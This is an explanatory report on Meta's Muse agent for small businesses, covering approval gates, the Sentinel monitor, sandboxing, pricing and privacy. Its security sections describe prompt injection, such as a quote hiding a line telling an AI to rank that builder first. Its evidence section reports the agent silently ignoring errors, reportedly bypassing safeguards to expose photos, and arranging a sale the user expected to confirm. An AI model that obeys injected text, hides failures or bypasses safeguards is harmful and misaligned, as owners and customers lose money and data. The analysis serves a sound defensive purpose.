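Meta Business Agent handles most replies to the public. Pogorelec, Foroudian and Guevara don't list phone calls among Muse's business tasks either, but an owner can add a service such as Bland to have Muse call a supplier.

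Muse can't do physical work, which limits the pitch more than payroll does for the owners Wang mentioned. It can help a plumber find customers, write estimates and notice that copper pipe has become more expensive, but the plumber still has to do the repairs that customers pay for.

### "Run your business" and the list

Almost everything Muse produces is an analysis, a suggestion or a draft. The main exceptions are sending an email, publishing a post and starting a campaign, which it does after the owner agrees. It doesn't decide what the firm sells, whom it hires or whether it borrows money, which is a large part of what people usually mean by running a business. Hale's TechRadar headline, which says the AI "can run your business for you", therefore overstates what the tasks on this list amount to.

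On a more generous reading, the owner still runs the business and Muse does the office work. The head of a big company also spends much of the day reading reports and approving drafts, but the staff who write them don't run the company. Muse offers a sole trader a little of that arrangement, with an agent in place of the staff. That would be useful, and it is closer to Foroudian's verdict that Muse supplements a firm's core systems.

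Anthropic also uses the phrase loosely. Its sales page lists closing the books and preparing payroll under the heading "Runs your business", then adds that the owner makes the decisions and signs off. In the launch announcement, *Claude for Small Business*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says "People run the business" and that Claude takes some of the late-night work. Her description fits Muse better than TechRadar's headline does, although Muse would leave more of that work, including the payroll, to the owner.

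Guevara suggests asking which tasks Muse can help with, how much review they need and what information Muse requires, rather than whether it can "run a business alone". An owner could answer these questions for one task in a month. The grocer might have Muse check the expenses, go through the same bills by hand, and compare the results and the time each check took.

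## What the owner must approve, and how that is enforced

Meta promises that the business version of Muse will not publish, send or spend anything without the user's approval. Pogorelec takes this promise from Meta's announcement, and Foroudian describes owners as keeping full control over the same three actions. These include the mistakes that customers and the bank would notice first, but don't obviously include changing a stock count or deleting a product page, which can also cost a shop money.

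To keep this promise, Meta tells the model to ask first and also put checks outside the model, where Muse isn't supposed to be able to override them. A model usually follows such an instruction, but it can misread a situation, or an outsider can mislead it.

### The computer Muse runs on

On the day Muse launched, Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI division, explained the design in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). He wrote that each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, which Meta calls the Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, although it may share its hardware with others. This one has its own browser, storage and memory, so Muse can work while the owner's phone is off.

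On each machine, Muse works in a closed compartment with the user's files and any programs it runs. Meta keeps the safety checks and the more sensitive data outside that compartment. Muse can have administrator powers inside the compartment, but not on the rest of the machine. If a malicious document tricked Muse into running a harmful program, the program would start inside the compartment, away from the firm's passwords.

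Sheasha writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed the system as if Muse might already be under attack, and tried to limit the damage. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and letting it act on their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

Muse can use a password or access token without seeing it. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that Muse gets surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials. An attacker who persuaded Muse to reveal all the information it had would then get only a surrogate, not the credentials for the firm's QuickBooks account. But the attacker could still try to persuade Muse to use those credentials, for example to look up the firm's customers and email the list to someone.

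Sentinel, the second agent on the machine, is meant to stop this. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel can allow an action, block it, or ask the user. It would presumably allow Muse to fetch last week's orders from Shopify, block an attempt to send the customer list to a stranger, and ask the user about an email to a supplier.

Meta keeps Sentinel separate from Muse, following a principle that other companies share. Microsoft argues that an agent can bypass any control within its reach, so developers should put controls where the agent can't reach them. Sentinel and Muse still run on the same virtual machine, however, so their separation depends on the barriers between them.

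### From a supplier's email to a reply

Suppose a café gets an email from its coffee roaster. The price of a bag is going up from $60 to $66, the next delivery will come on Tuesday instead of Monday, and the roaster wants to know how many bags to send.

Muse reads the email, looks up earlier orders in QuickBooks and finds that the café usually buys ten bags. It drafts a reply that accepts the Tuesday delivery and orders ten more. Sentinel has to allow the requests to the email service and QuickBooks, but the owner doesn't need to do anything yet, so all this could happen at five in the morning.

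Muse then tries to send the reply. Sentinel has no obvious reason to block an ordinary message to a known supplier, but Meta counts sending an email as a sensitive action, so the owner gets a request to approve the message before it goes out. The owner reads the draft, remembers there are still two bags in the cupboard, and has Muse change ten bags to eight.

Once the owner approves the reply, the system uses the stored credential to send it from the café's own email account. The roaster may never know that an agent wrote it. Muse also records the reply in its log, which lists planned and past actions. If ten bags arrive on Tuesday anyway, the owner can check what the café ordered before complaining to the roaster.

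With read-only access to the inbox, Muse could still write the draft, but the owner would have to send it. This would be slower, but the protection would no longer depend on Sentinel alone, because the email service should also block Muse from sending anything. A café that sends three supplier emails a week would lose very little time.

### What an owner can allow in advance

An owner can limit a permission by task, service, amount or time, and would do well to use all four wherever the app offers them. For example, the café could let Muse reorder coffee from this roaster only, for up to $700 at a time, until the end of December. The $700 limit caps the cost of one mistake. The end date matters because people forget what they've allowed, especially if they allowed it during a busy month.

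Link, the Stripe wallet described earlier, gives Muse a single-use card number for each purchase, so a thief can't use the number if a website later leaks it. Meta says Link also covers damaged and lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, though an owner would need to check whether that includes goods bought for a business. Free returns would help a café that ordered the wrong cups, but it would still have to wait for the right ones.

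The table shows how the promise applies to common actions and marks the answers that are inferred from Meta's wording.

| What Muse wants to do | Does someone have to agree each time? |
| --- | --- |
| Read sales figures from a connected account | Probably not, once the owner has connected it |
| Search the web for a cheaper supplier | Probably not |
| Send an email | Yes |
| Buy something | Yes |
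| Publish an Instagram post | Yes, under the business promise |
| Start an ad campaign | Yes, under the business promise |
| Post an alert to staff in Slack | It should, since this is sending something |
| Change a price in Shopify | Unclear |

If Muse detects at noon that the café's card payments have stopped, a Slack alert that waits for the owner's approval is of little use to the staff at the till. But if Muse sends the alert without waiting, nobody has approved that particular message. An owner might reasonably allow this for alerts to staff but not for anything customers see.

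Meta's promise also refers to the user's approval, and the user isn't always the owner. An employee who connects a work account to their own Muse would normally be the one to approve what it does. A shop that wants the owner to see every ad before it runs would need to set its own rule or restrict the employee's access to the ad account.

### Whether new ad campaigns start paused

Among the writers on the business launch, only Cross reports that new campaigns start paused, and Cross cites no Meta document for it. The business promise doesn't confirm this, because Muse could ask for approval in the chat and then start the campaign immediately, with no further step in Ads Manager, and the promise would still be kept.

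The claim is believable because other companies do the same. *Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Supermetrics, a marketing-data company, lets Anthropic's Claude create campaigns that stay paused until a person activates them. More than 6,000 customers had used Supermetrics' connector since February. Starting ads paused is therefore a normal precaution when AI builds them, but this isn't evidence that Muse does it.

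An owner can check in a few minutes whether Muse creates campaigns as paused. They can ask it for a campaign with a $5 budget and a start date next month, then look at the campaign's status in Ads Manager. At worst, the test costs $5.

### Approving without reading

An owner who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests. Anthropic saw this with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which used to ask for permission at each turn. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that people give each request less attention as they see more of them. It has since built a mode that approves the safer actions automatically.

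The 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because someone who read every request would also approve 93% if that share were fine. Nor does it show how many of the bad requests people catch, which matters more. But Anthropic's explanation fits ordinary experience, since few people read the terms before they click "accept", and an owner with customers waiting has even less time.

Suppose Muse sends an owner 30 requests a day. Reading each one properly takes 40 seconds, or 20 minutes a day. Glancing at each takes 3 seconds, or a minute and a half a day. If only one request a week contains a mistake, the owner can glance at everything for days without any bad result, and will probably come to see the extra 18 minutes as wasted. The request with the mistake looks like all the others, so the owner could easily approve it too.

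Microsoft likewise says of agents in large companies that the platform with the most approval gates isn't necessarily the safest. The usual compromise is to let an agent do low-risk work without asking and require approval only for actions that matter. Meta says that Muse checks with people before "sensitive actions" and that Sentinel asks for permission "when needed", which leaves room for this approach.

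This compromise is sensible, but it makes the business promise harder to interpret. For example, an owner might tell Muse to email a sales summary to a business partner every Monday. If "approval" means agreeing to each email, the owner has to open the app every Monday, and the summary is only half automated. If it means agreeing once to the whole arrangement, Muse can keep the promise even though the partner receives figures the owner has never seen.

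Meta's launch post supports the stricter meaning for emails, since it gives sending one as an example of when Muse asks for approval. But an owner who lets Muse send email as well as read it may be giving it a standing permission. It's unclear how Muse treats a repeated email that the owner has already authorised. An owner can test this too by scheduling a daily message to their own address and seeing whether Muse asks on the second day.

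Under the looser meaning, an owner who approves the Monday summary once and uses the time saved to review a $4,000 order carefully is probably safer than one who approves both with the same quick tap. But owners should know which arrangement they have, because someone who believes nothing is sent without their approval won't think to check last Monday's email.

### What approval can't catch

Even a careful owner can approve a mistake. In the café's reply to the roaster, for example, Muse might order twenty bags instead of ten because it misread the books, where two past orders of ten appeared on one invoice. The owner could miss the error because the email is polite, the price is correct and twenty is a believable number. If the owner approves it, the café pays $660 for ten extra bags, and the last of them may go stale.

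Sentinel probably wouldn't catch this error either. It can recognise an email to a stranger or a payment to an odd website, but an order for twenty bags of coffee doesn't look dangerous. Catching the error takes someone who knows how much coffee the café sells, and the approval request would have to show where the number came from, such as "Twenty bags, based on invoice 1182", so that the owner could check it.

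A bad recommendation can be harder to spot than a wrong number. Suppose Muse advises the café to stop supplying pastries to a nearby office because the office always pays late. The owner agrees and approves a polite, accurate email ending the arrangement. Muse asked for approval as promised, but only for the email. The owner had already made the expensive decision by accepting the advice, because the office's staff also bought most of the café's lunches.

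Prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which someone puts text in an email, web page or document, hoping an agent will mistake it for an instruction. A person would be suspicious of an invoice that told them to forward the firm's customer list, but an agent may not distinguish that line from its owner's instructions, because it reads both as the same kind of text.

Small firms are unusually exposed to this. A private person can ignore emails from strangers, but a business has to read them because some may come from new customers. It also has to open quotes, invoices, job applications and complaints. Any of these could contain text aimed at an agent, and the sender can deliver it without breaking into anything.

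In a guide for developers, Meta calls prompt injection a known risk that could expose private data or force an agent to act on a user's behalf. The guide proposes an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do no more than two of three things without supervision, such as a person's approval: read material from untrusted sources, have access to private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world.

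Muse does all three as soon as a shop connects its books and an inbox Muse can send from. Under Meta's own rule, the owner's approval is therefore part of what makes running such an agent acceptable. That is a lot of responsibility for someone who is approving requests between customers.

Muse has defences besides approval. Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, and that separate AI models check its inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. Meta also tested Muse against simulated attackers. These measures should stop many attempts, but Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests it expects some to get through.

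Approval works best against an injection that makes Muse do something odd, such as emailing a stranger, and works badly when the injection only changes what Muse tells the owner. Suppose a shop asks three builders for quotes, and one of them hides a line in its quote telling any AI reader to rank it first. If Muse then recommends that builder, the owner has nothing to approve, because Muse hasn't published, sent or spent anything. Approval only comes up when the owner hires the builder, and by then they think the choice was their own.

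Old-fashioned fraud can get through in the same way. For example, a fraudster forges an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and Muse puts the new account number in a list of bills to pay. The owner may trust the list more than they would have trusted the email, because the list doesn't show the email's bad spelling or strange address. Before paying a new account, the owner should still phone the supplier on a number they already have.

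### Security flaws and Meta's response

All of these protections depend on the machine itself being secure. Researchers and Meta's own engineers have found several flaws in it, some before Muse was available to the public.

The earliest became public in October, when the technology site 404 Media reported on internal Meta documents and quoted an anonymous Meta source. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

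Three Meta executives confirmed the effort in an internal post. They wrote that it began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after people had started using Muse. The anonymous source called the results "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

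That prediction comes from one unnamed person, and it deserves less weight than the internal post. Koebler notes that a last-minute security push isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the flaw let malware already on a user's Mac take over their Muse. Meta fixed the app within a day. By then, people had downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, a count that isn't limited to Macs.

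Malware on a shop's computer is harmful even without Muse, but Muse may give an intruder more to use by connecting that computer to the shop's books, payments and email all at once. The flaw also exposes a weakness in the approval process, since an intruder who controls the app where the owner approves actions may be able to approve them too.

News of another flaw came less than a week later, two days before Meta launched the business version. The technology publication The Information first reported it. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary of that report, says the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

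Meta at first gave the flaw its third-highest severity level and has also strengthened its safety warning to users, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). That severity level seems low for access to the machine that holds a user's data and credentials, though a flaw can be hard to exploit even if its effects would be serious. The stronger warning is useful, but it relies partly on users to protect themselves, and some of them, such as a florist, have probably never heard of a virtual machine.

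The most recent report, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 24 November, describes a chain of flaws, found by researchers, through which one malicious web page could expose a user's private conversations with Muse. For a business, these could include the growth plan, the names of late payers and the owner's comments about staff. The approval promise may not help here, because reading a conversation doesn't require Muse to publish, send or spend anything.

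Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone on the day Muse launched, after running it privately. It pays up to $300,000, the highest sum on its bounty site, for a flaw that lets someone break out of a virtual machine and reach Meta's own systems. A large reward gives researchers a reason to report a flaw to Meta instead of selling it to criminals. It also draws more people to look for flaws, so a steady run of reports in the first three months is partly a sign that the programme works.

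A flaw that a researcher reports is also very different from a theft. Still, these reports concern the separation between one user's Muse and everything else, and the rest of the design depends on that separation. They are another reason to add connections gradually, leaving the inbox and the books until last.

Columbus found that companies' security teams have no central view of what Muse can access. In a firm where five people use Muse, the owner would have to ask each of them which work accounts they've connected, and ask again when someone leaves.

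## What it costs in money and data

Muse has a free plan and two paid ones, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. All three include the business skills and connectors at no extra charge, but each person in a firm who wants full use of Muse will probably need their own plan.

Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need. Alexandr Wang told Axios that the vast majority of users should be able to stay on the free tier, and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover the cost of computing. But he said this three weeks before the business launch, and a shop that uses Muse to monitor its inbox and sales all day may use far more computing than someone planning a holiday.

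### What the limits allow

The plans differ mainly in how much work Muse can do each week. Meta measures this in tokens, the units of text an AI model reads and writes, each about four characters long. The free plan's limit is 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Foroudian puts the weekly limit at about 500 million for the Power plan and about 3 billion for the Maximum plan.

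The free plan's 100 million tokens a week would fill hundreds of novels, but an agent uses tokens much faster than a chatbot does because the model typically rereads its instructions, the conversation and any documents it needs at each step of a job. If an expense check took 40 steps and Muse reread 50,000 tokens at each one, the check would use 2 million tokens, and the free plan would cover 50 such checks a week.

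Background work could use a lot of tokens too. If Muse checked the inbox every 15 minutes, day and night, and read 50,000 tokens each time, it would use almost 34 million a week, a third of the free limit, without any requests from the owner. These figures are invented, and it's unclear whether Meta counts reread tokens in full. An owner can get a real figure by using the free plan for a normal week.

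| Plan | Price per person | Weekly tokens | Expense checks a week, at 2 million tokens each | Three people for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | 100 million | 50 | $0 |
| Power | $20 a month | About 500 million | 250 | $720 |
| Maximum | $100 a month | About 3 billion | 1,500 | $3,600 |

Maximum costs five times as much as Power and includes six times the tokens, so it is slightly cheaper per token for someone who uses them all. Anyone who rarely reaches the Power limit would waste $80 a month by choosing it.

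In November, Meta began letting paying users in the United States have Muse phone American businesses, after small-scale testing that began in September (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). The cheapest paid plan still cost $20 a month. A florist could have Muse call a wholesaler about tulips without adding a separate calling service such as Bland, but couldn't have it call a customer at home. Canadian subscribers don't get the feature (Qureshi, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*).

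### A shop with three staff

A three-person shop would pay $720 a year if everyone had Power and $3,600 if everyone had Maximum. Few shops that size would need a paid plan for everyone. The owner might use Power for the books, email and advertising, while two assistants draft posts on the free plan. That would cost $240 a year.

Sharing one login would be cheaper still, but it's a bad idea even if Meta's terms permit it. Each Muse has one memory and one set of connected accounts, so the shop assistants could read the owner's email and ask Muse what the shop earns. They could also approve purchases, and the log might not show who approved each one.

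Microsoft similarly lets only the subscription's owner use the AI features in its Microsoft 365 plans for individuals, and this seems to apply even to the Family plan. Those plans aren't designed for firms, so Claude for Small Business is a closer rival to Muse. A price comparison between the two should include the payroll work that Anthropic promises and Muse can't do. If an owner values an hour at $30, an agent that saves one more hour of payroll work a month is worth up to $30 more a month.

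### How much time Muse has to save

If an hour of the user's time is worth $30, a Power subscription pays for itself by saving 40 minutes a month, and a Maximum subscription by saving 3 hours and 20 minutes. The whole three-person shop would have to save a total of 2 hours a month on Power or 10 hours on Maximum.

These are net savings, so the owner has to subtract the time spent checking Muse's work. The full sum is:

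hours Muse must save = monthly price ÷ value of an hour + hours spent checking

In the earlier example, reading 30 approval requests properly took 20 minutes a day, or 7 hours and 20 minutes over 22 working days. The table compares this with a lighter user who spends 5 minutes a day, with an hour again valued at $30.

| Plan | To cover the price alone | With 5 minutes of checking a day | With 20 minutes of checking a day |
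| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0 | 1 hr 50 min | 7 hr 20 min |
| Power | 40 min | 2 hr 30 min | 8 hr |
| Maximum | 3 hr 20 min | 5 hr 10 min | 10 hr 40 min |

The heavier user spends $220 worth of time a month on checking, which is 11 times the price of Power. If Muse saves that user only seven hours, even the free plan isn't worth using.

The subscription looks cheaper the more an hour of the owner's time is worth. A plumber who charges $90 an hour recovers the price of Power if it frees about 13 minutes for paid work. Using that time for leisure is still pleasant, but it brings in no money to cover the subscription.

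Some of Muse's work doesn't save time. If Muse writes a growth plan that the owner would never have written, the owner just spends perhaps half an hour reading it. The plan is worth having only if it brings in more profit than that half hour is worth.

Moving from Power to Maximum costs another $80 a month. To justify the upgrade, the extra tokens have to save a further 2 hours and 40 minutes each month, plus the time spent checking the extra work.

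### What Meta earns from Muse

Subscriptions are probably the smallest part of what Meta hopes to earn from Muse, since it expects that most people won't buy one. Wang told Axios that the company was exploring "commerce opportunities" but gave no details.

Meta could charge a commission on what Muse buys, though it hasn't announced one. A small firm might then have to pay Meta a share of each order that a shopper's Muse places. When the firm asks its own Muse to find the cheapest paper cups, Meta might earn more from one supplier than another. Owners have reason to watch for a commission, because it would change how much they could trust Muse's choice of supplier.

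If a shop raises its Meta ad budget from $300 to $400 a month, Meta takes in another $100, the same as it gets from a Maximum subscription. Even on the free plan, Muse can now help the owner decide how much to spend on ads.

### Advice from the company that sells the ads

Meta says that Muse carries no advertising and that the company doesn't share people's Muse conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its ad systems. Both assurances are useful, but neither rules out Muse recommending that an owner spend too much on Instagram.

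The conflict of interest is a reason to check Muse's advice, but it doesn't prove the advice is biased. Meta also has a reason to keep the advice honest, since a shop that wastes $500 on ads may never buy more. That restrains Meta only if the owner can tell the money was wasted, which is difficult.

Advertising platforms usually credit a sale to an ad if the buyer saw or clicked it shortly beforehand, although some of those people would have bought anyway. Suppose a toy shop spends $200 on an ad over two weeks and gets 50 orders, 20 of which the platform credits to the ad. The ad seems to have cost $10 per order. The shop then pauses the ad for two weeks and still gets 42 orders. By that comparison, the ad brought in only 8 orders, at $25 each.

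If the shop makes $15 on an order before advertising costs, the first figure would justify buying more ads, while the second would justify stopping. Muse could mistakenly recommend buying more, because the first figure is in the ad account and nobody has run the test that would produce the second. A small shop's orders can easily vary by eight from one fortnight to the next, so the owner should repeat the test a few times, avoiding Christmas.

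An owner could also connect an agent that Meta doesn't own, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to the same ad account and ask whether to raise, keep or cut the budget. But that agent could make the same mistake if it relied on the sales the platform credits to its ads, so the owner should also give it the results of the pause.

The owner could also ask Muse how best to spend the $300 if Meta's ads weren't available. If it suggests a stall at the school fair or a discount for regular customers, the owner can compare those with the campaign. Otherwise, Muse may treat a request for more customers as a request for an ad.

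### What Meta can do with connected data

A firm's data stays mainly on the user's own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Sheasha calls this machine the "system of record" for everything a person puts into Muse, but says limited data leaves it for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (reports on how the software is working). So when a grocer asks why the dairy bill rose, at least some of the figures have to reach the model.

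By default, Meta can use people's interactions with its models for training, but users can opt out. In a shop with three people, each presumably has to do so separately. If the owner opts out but the shop assistant forgets, Meta could still train on a customer's complaint that both had shared with Muse.

Meta's prices for developers suggest how much it values training data. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* reports that developers who let Meta train on their traffic pay 8% of the normal rate for the text they send to the model, although Meta limits them to 100 requests a minute instead of 3,000. The prices reported for Muse plans include no such discount. An owner who leaves training on gives Meta data and gets nothing in return, so most firms should turn it off on the first day.

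SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's AI division, told Wired that the company could technically look at the data inside a user's virtual machine, but its rules forbid this. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) adds that Meta's history of privacy controversies may make people more sceptical of such promises. Many online services require similar trust, but most don't hold a firm's email, books and sales together.

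The promise about ad systems has a practical limit, because Muse can't create a campaign without giving Meta's ad system the text, budget and intended audience. If the owner also approved using a list of past customers to choose that audience, the list would presumably go there too. A request to use customer data therefore deserves a closer reading than one about the wording of an ad.

Users can tell Muse to forget specific things. Disconnecting QuickBooks stops Muse from fetching more records. It's unclear whether that also deletes the copies and reports Muse has already made, or what happens to data Meta has already used for training. An owner who wants to stop using Muse should delete the files and memories before disconnecting the services.

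### Muse and the Meta AI app

Owners could easily confuse Muse for Small Business with the separate Meta AI app, which has looser terms. When Meta released the app's Mac version in August, Axios reported that the company could use any data people shared with it, including data from business Google accounts, to train future AI systems and target ads. The app has an Incognito Mode, which processes chats where Meta can't read them.

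| Question | Muse | Meta AI app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can Meta train its models on the data? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, including data from connected business accounts |
| Can Meta use it to target ads? | Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data on the virtual machine with its ad systems | Yes |
| Can Meta read it? | Technically yes, but its policy forbids this | Not in Incognito Mode |
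| How long does Meta keep it? | Users can have Muse forget specific things | As long as Meta needs it, for at least some data |

Meta says in a disclosure that, for the app, it decides case by case how long it needs "Related Service Data". It lists providing and improving its products, "including ads", among its uses for the data.

Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records a similar change in Facebook's own terms. Facebook also widened what it collects about people's activity outside Meta's products. Meta's promise for Muse is stricter, but it covers only Muse, and Meta may learn about a firm in other ways.

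This matters most to owners who tried the August app. A baker who connected a Google Workspace account to Meta AI in August, and then to Muse in October, has given Meta access to the same inbox under two sets of terms. Opting out of training in Muse may not affect the first connection, so the baker should also disconnect the account in the Meta AI app.

### Customers' records

An owner can accept these terms for the firm's own figures, but the inbox and order history also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Those customers didn't choose Muse, and they can't use the owner's settings to opt out of training.

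Some of that information may reach Meta even if the owner doesn't connect a business account. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Wired report that security researchers found the Muse app extracting information about users' personal contacts. A sole trader's contacts are often also a customer list. The owner can refuse the app access to the phone's contacts, but it's unclear whether that would have prevented the extraction.

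Foroudian considers Muse less suitable for firms with complex regulatory obligations. An American physiotherapy clinic covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would normally need a written agreement before letting a supplier handle patients' records, and a general promise of privacy isn't a substitute. Unless Meta signs such an agreement, the clinic should keep Muse away from patient records and any inbox that patients write to.

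A toy shop has fewer obligations, but it can still give Muse less data. Muse needs only products, dates and amounts to find out what sells in November. The owner could export last year's orders, delete the names, emails and addresses, and give Muse the remaining columns. This takes ten minutes, and Muse can't leak the deleted details. This method won't work for answering customers' emails, so the owner has to decide whether that help is worth the added risk of a leak.

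### The Confidential VM

Meta has promised a version of the virtual machine, called the Muse Confidential VM, that Meta can't read. Everything on it, including the user's data and conversations, would be encrypted with a key that only the user holds. In September, Meta planned to introduce it before the end of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

Muse has to read the data while the owner is asleep, so ordinary encryption wouldn't be enough. SiliconANGLE reports that each Confidential VM would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where the processor keeps data unreadable to whoever operates the machine. In a typical design, the user's phone first checks cryptographic proof of which software is running there, then releases the decryption key to that software. The agent can then work on the data inside the protected area.

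This would protect a firm's data with a technical barrier instead of a rule against looking at it. A Meta employee, or a thief who had broken into Meta's systems, should find only scrambled data. It's unclear how Meta would protect the data that leaves the machine to run the AI model, and a business should want an answer before treating the whole service as private.

The new machine wouldn't protect a firm from malicious emails or mistaken approvals, and the owner would have to keep the key safe. If the owner loses the key and nobody else has a copy, Meta presumably can't recover the data, so the firm should keep another copy of its invoices elsewhere.

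## What evidence there is that it works

There seems to be no independent test of Muse's business features. Nobody appears to have counted how many billing mistakes Muse finds in a real firm's books, or compared shops that ran its campaigns with shops that didn't. The available evidence covers how many people use Muse, what reviewers thought of it as a personal agent, and how well other AI agents did at running small businesses.

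Endorsements are the weakest evidence that Muse works. Canva and Shopify both gain if Muse sends them work, so their support mainly shows that the connections exist. Meta chose the grocer and the orchard owner for its launch material, and it is very unlikely to have chosen an owner who had given up on Muse.

In October Meta described what owners generally ask Muse for. According to Hutchinson, the most common request is to assess which of the firm's ads are working, and one of Meta's sample prompts is a request for the best-performing ads "and why". It is hard to know why an ad performs well if the shop has never tested its ads, for instance by pausing one. Many owners also use Muse to work out how to structure a campaign. If these requests are representative, owners use Muse more to analyze their advertising than to run the firm.

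### How many people use it

Mark Zuckerberg gave the first large user figures on 21 October, when Meta reported its third-quarter results. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent and that a quarter of them used it daily. The Associated Press story *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives the same total. Neither article gives a number for businesses.

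The most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200. These figures don't separate personal use from business use, so they show little about how businesses use Muse.

Outside estimates support Meta's totals. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites a Sensor Tower estimate of 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, which matches Zuckerberg's figure of a quarter of 10 million. Earlier, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way. The other million or so may have been reading the results of Muse's background work.

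Sensor Tower also estimated how many people came back after installing the app.

| Share of US users who returned | Muse | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days after installing | 30% | 19% |
| 14 days after installing | 23% | 16% |

Muse does well by this measure, though 77 of every 100 people who installed it didn't return at the two-week mark. Some of them may still be satisfied users. For example, an owner who opens Muse only to read a Monday report could be counted among the 77, depending on the day they installed it.

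Meta also advertised Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that the agent took up 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. Advertising on that scale could explain many of the downloads, but it explains less well why people came back.

The number of firms that keep paying would be better evidence, since an owner who has paid $20 a month for a year has presumably decided that Muse is worth it. Zuckerberg mentioned paid subscriptions for owners who want to grow their business with Muse, according to the translation of the call in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. But he didn't say how many subscribers there are. He also said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so the commission on Muse's purchases is now a stated plan.

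### What reviewers found

Most of the reviewers who tried Muse liked it. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) found "very little learning curve" after a few days. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026), who had been slow to embrace AI, concluded that Muse was "actually pretty good". TechRadar, which had doubted that small firms needed the business version, also published a hands-on article, *I gave Muse access to my personal data*. Its headline also says that personal agents "are probably going to change the world".

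The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) is more critical. It relays one writer's test of Muse on email, credit cards, health data and the logistics of having children.

These were mostly personal jobs, which are easier to judge than business ones. Someone who asks Muse to organise a family's week will know by the end of it whether the plan was any good, but a shop that follows Muse's growth plan may wait six months for a result. Even then, sales could have risen for another reason, such as a new bus stop outside. Still, the reviewers can reasonably judge ease of use, which matters to an owner who has no time to learn new software.

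Meta's internal tests before the launch had mixed results, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. In one test, an agent that was supposed to watch a web page for scarce tickets stopped refreshing it. Employees also said the agent sometimes silently ignored errors, and one said it had bypassed safeguards and exposed personal photos.

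The silent errors would worry a business most. TWiT.tv's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), which accompanies a video of Muse doing simple, hard and odd jobs, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, using a tool, checking the result and repeating. An agent that ignores an error has in effect skipped the check. Suppose Muse loses its connection to QuickBooks on Thursday and reports on Friday that it found no unusual expenses. The owner would take this as good news, because the report would look the same if Muse had checked the records and found nothing unusual. Owners can guard against this by having Muse start every report with the date of the newest record it read.

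These faults date from before 8 September, and Meta may have fixed them. Meta has since released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg told analysts that it had improved Muse's answers and user retention. Meta hasn't published an error rate for either version.

In a case closer to business use, Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking him each time. EconoTimes reports that Muse arranged for a buyer to pick up a keyboard, and that Robb had expected to confirm the pickup before anyone came to his building. David Singleton of Meta said the company's review found no breach of its privacy controls.

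Both of them could be right. Muse seems to have stayed within the permission, which was wider than Robb had realised. In a narrow sense it did its job well, since it found a time for the sale. But a furniture shop that lets Muse answer questions about opening hours could likewise find that Muse has agreed to deliver a sofa on Sunday. The case also shows that, at least on Marketplace, what Meta means by approval can be a standing permission from the user instead of a fresh request for each message.

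### AI agents that ran a shop

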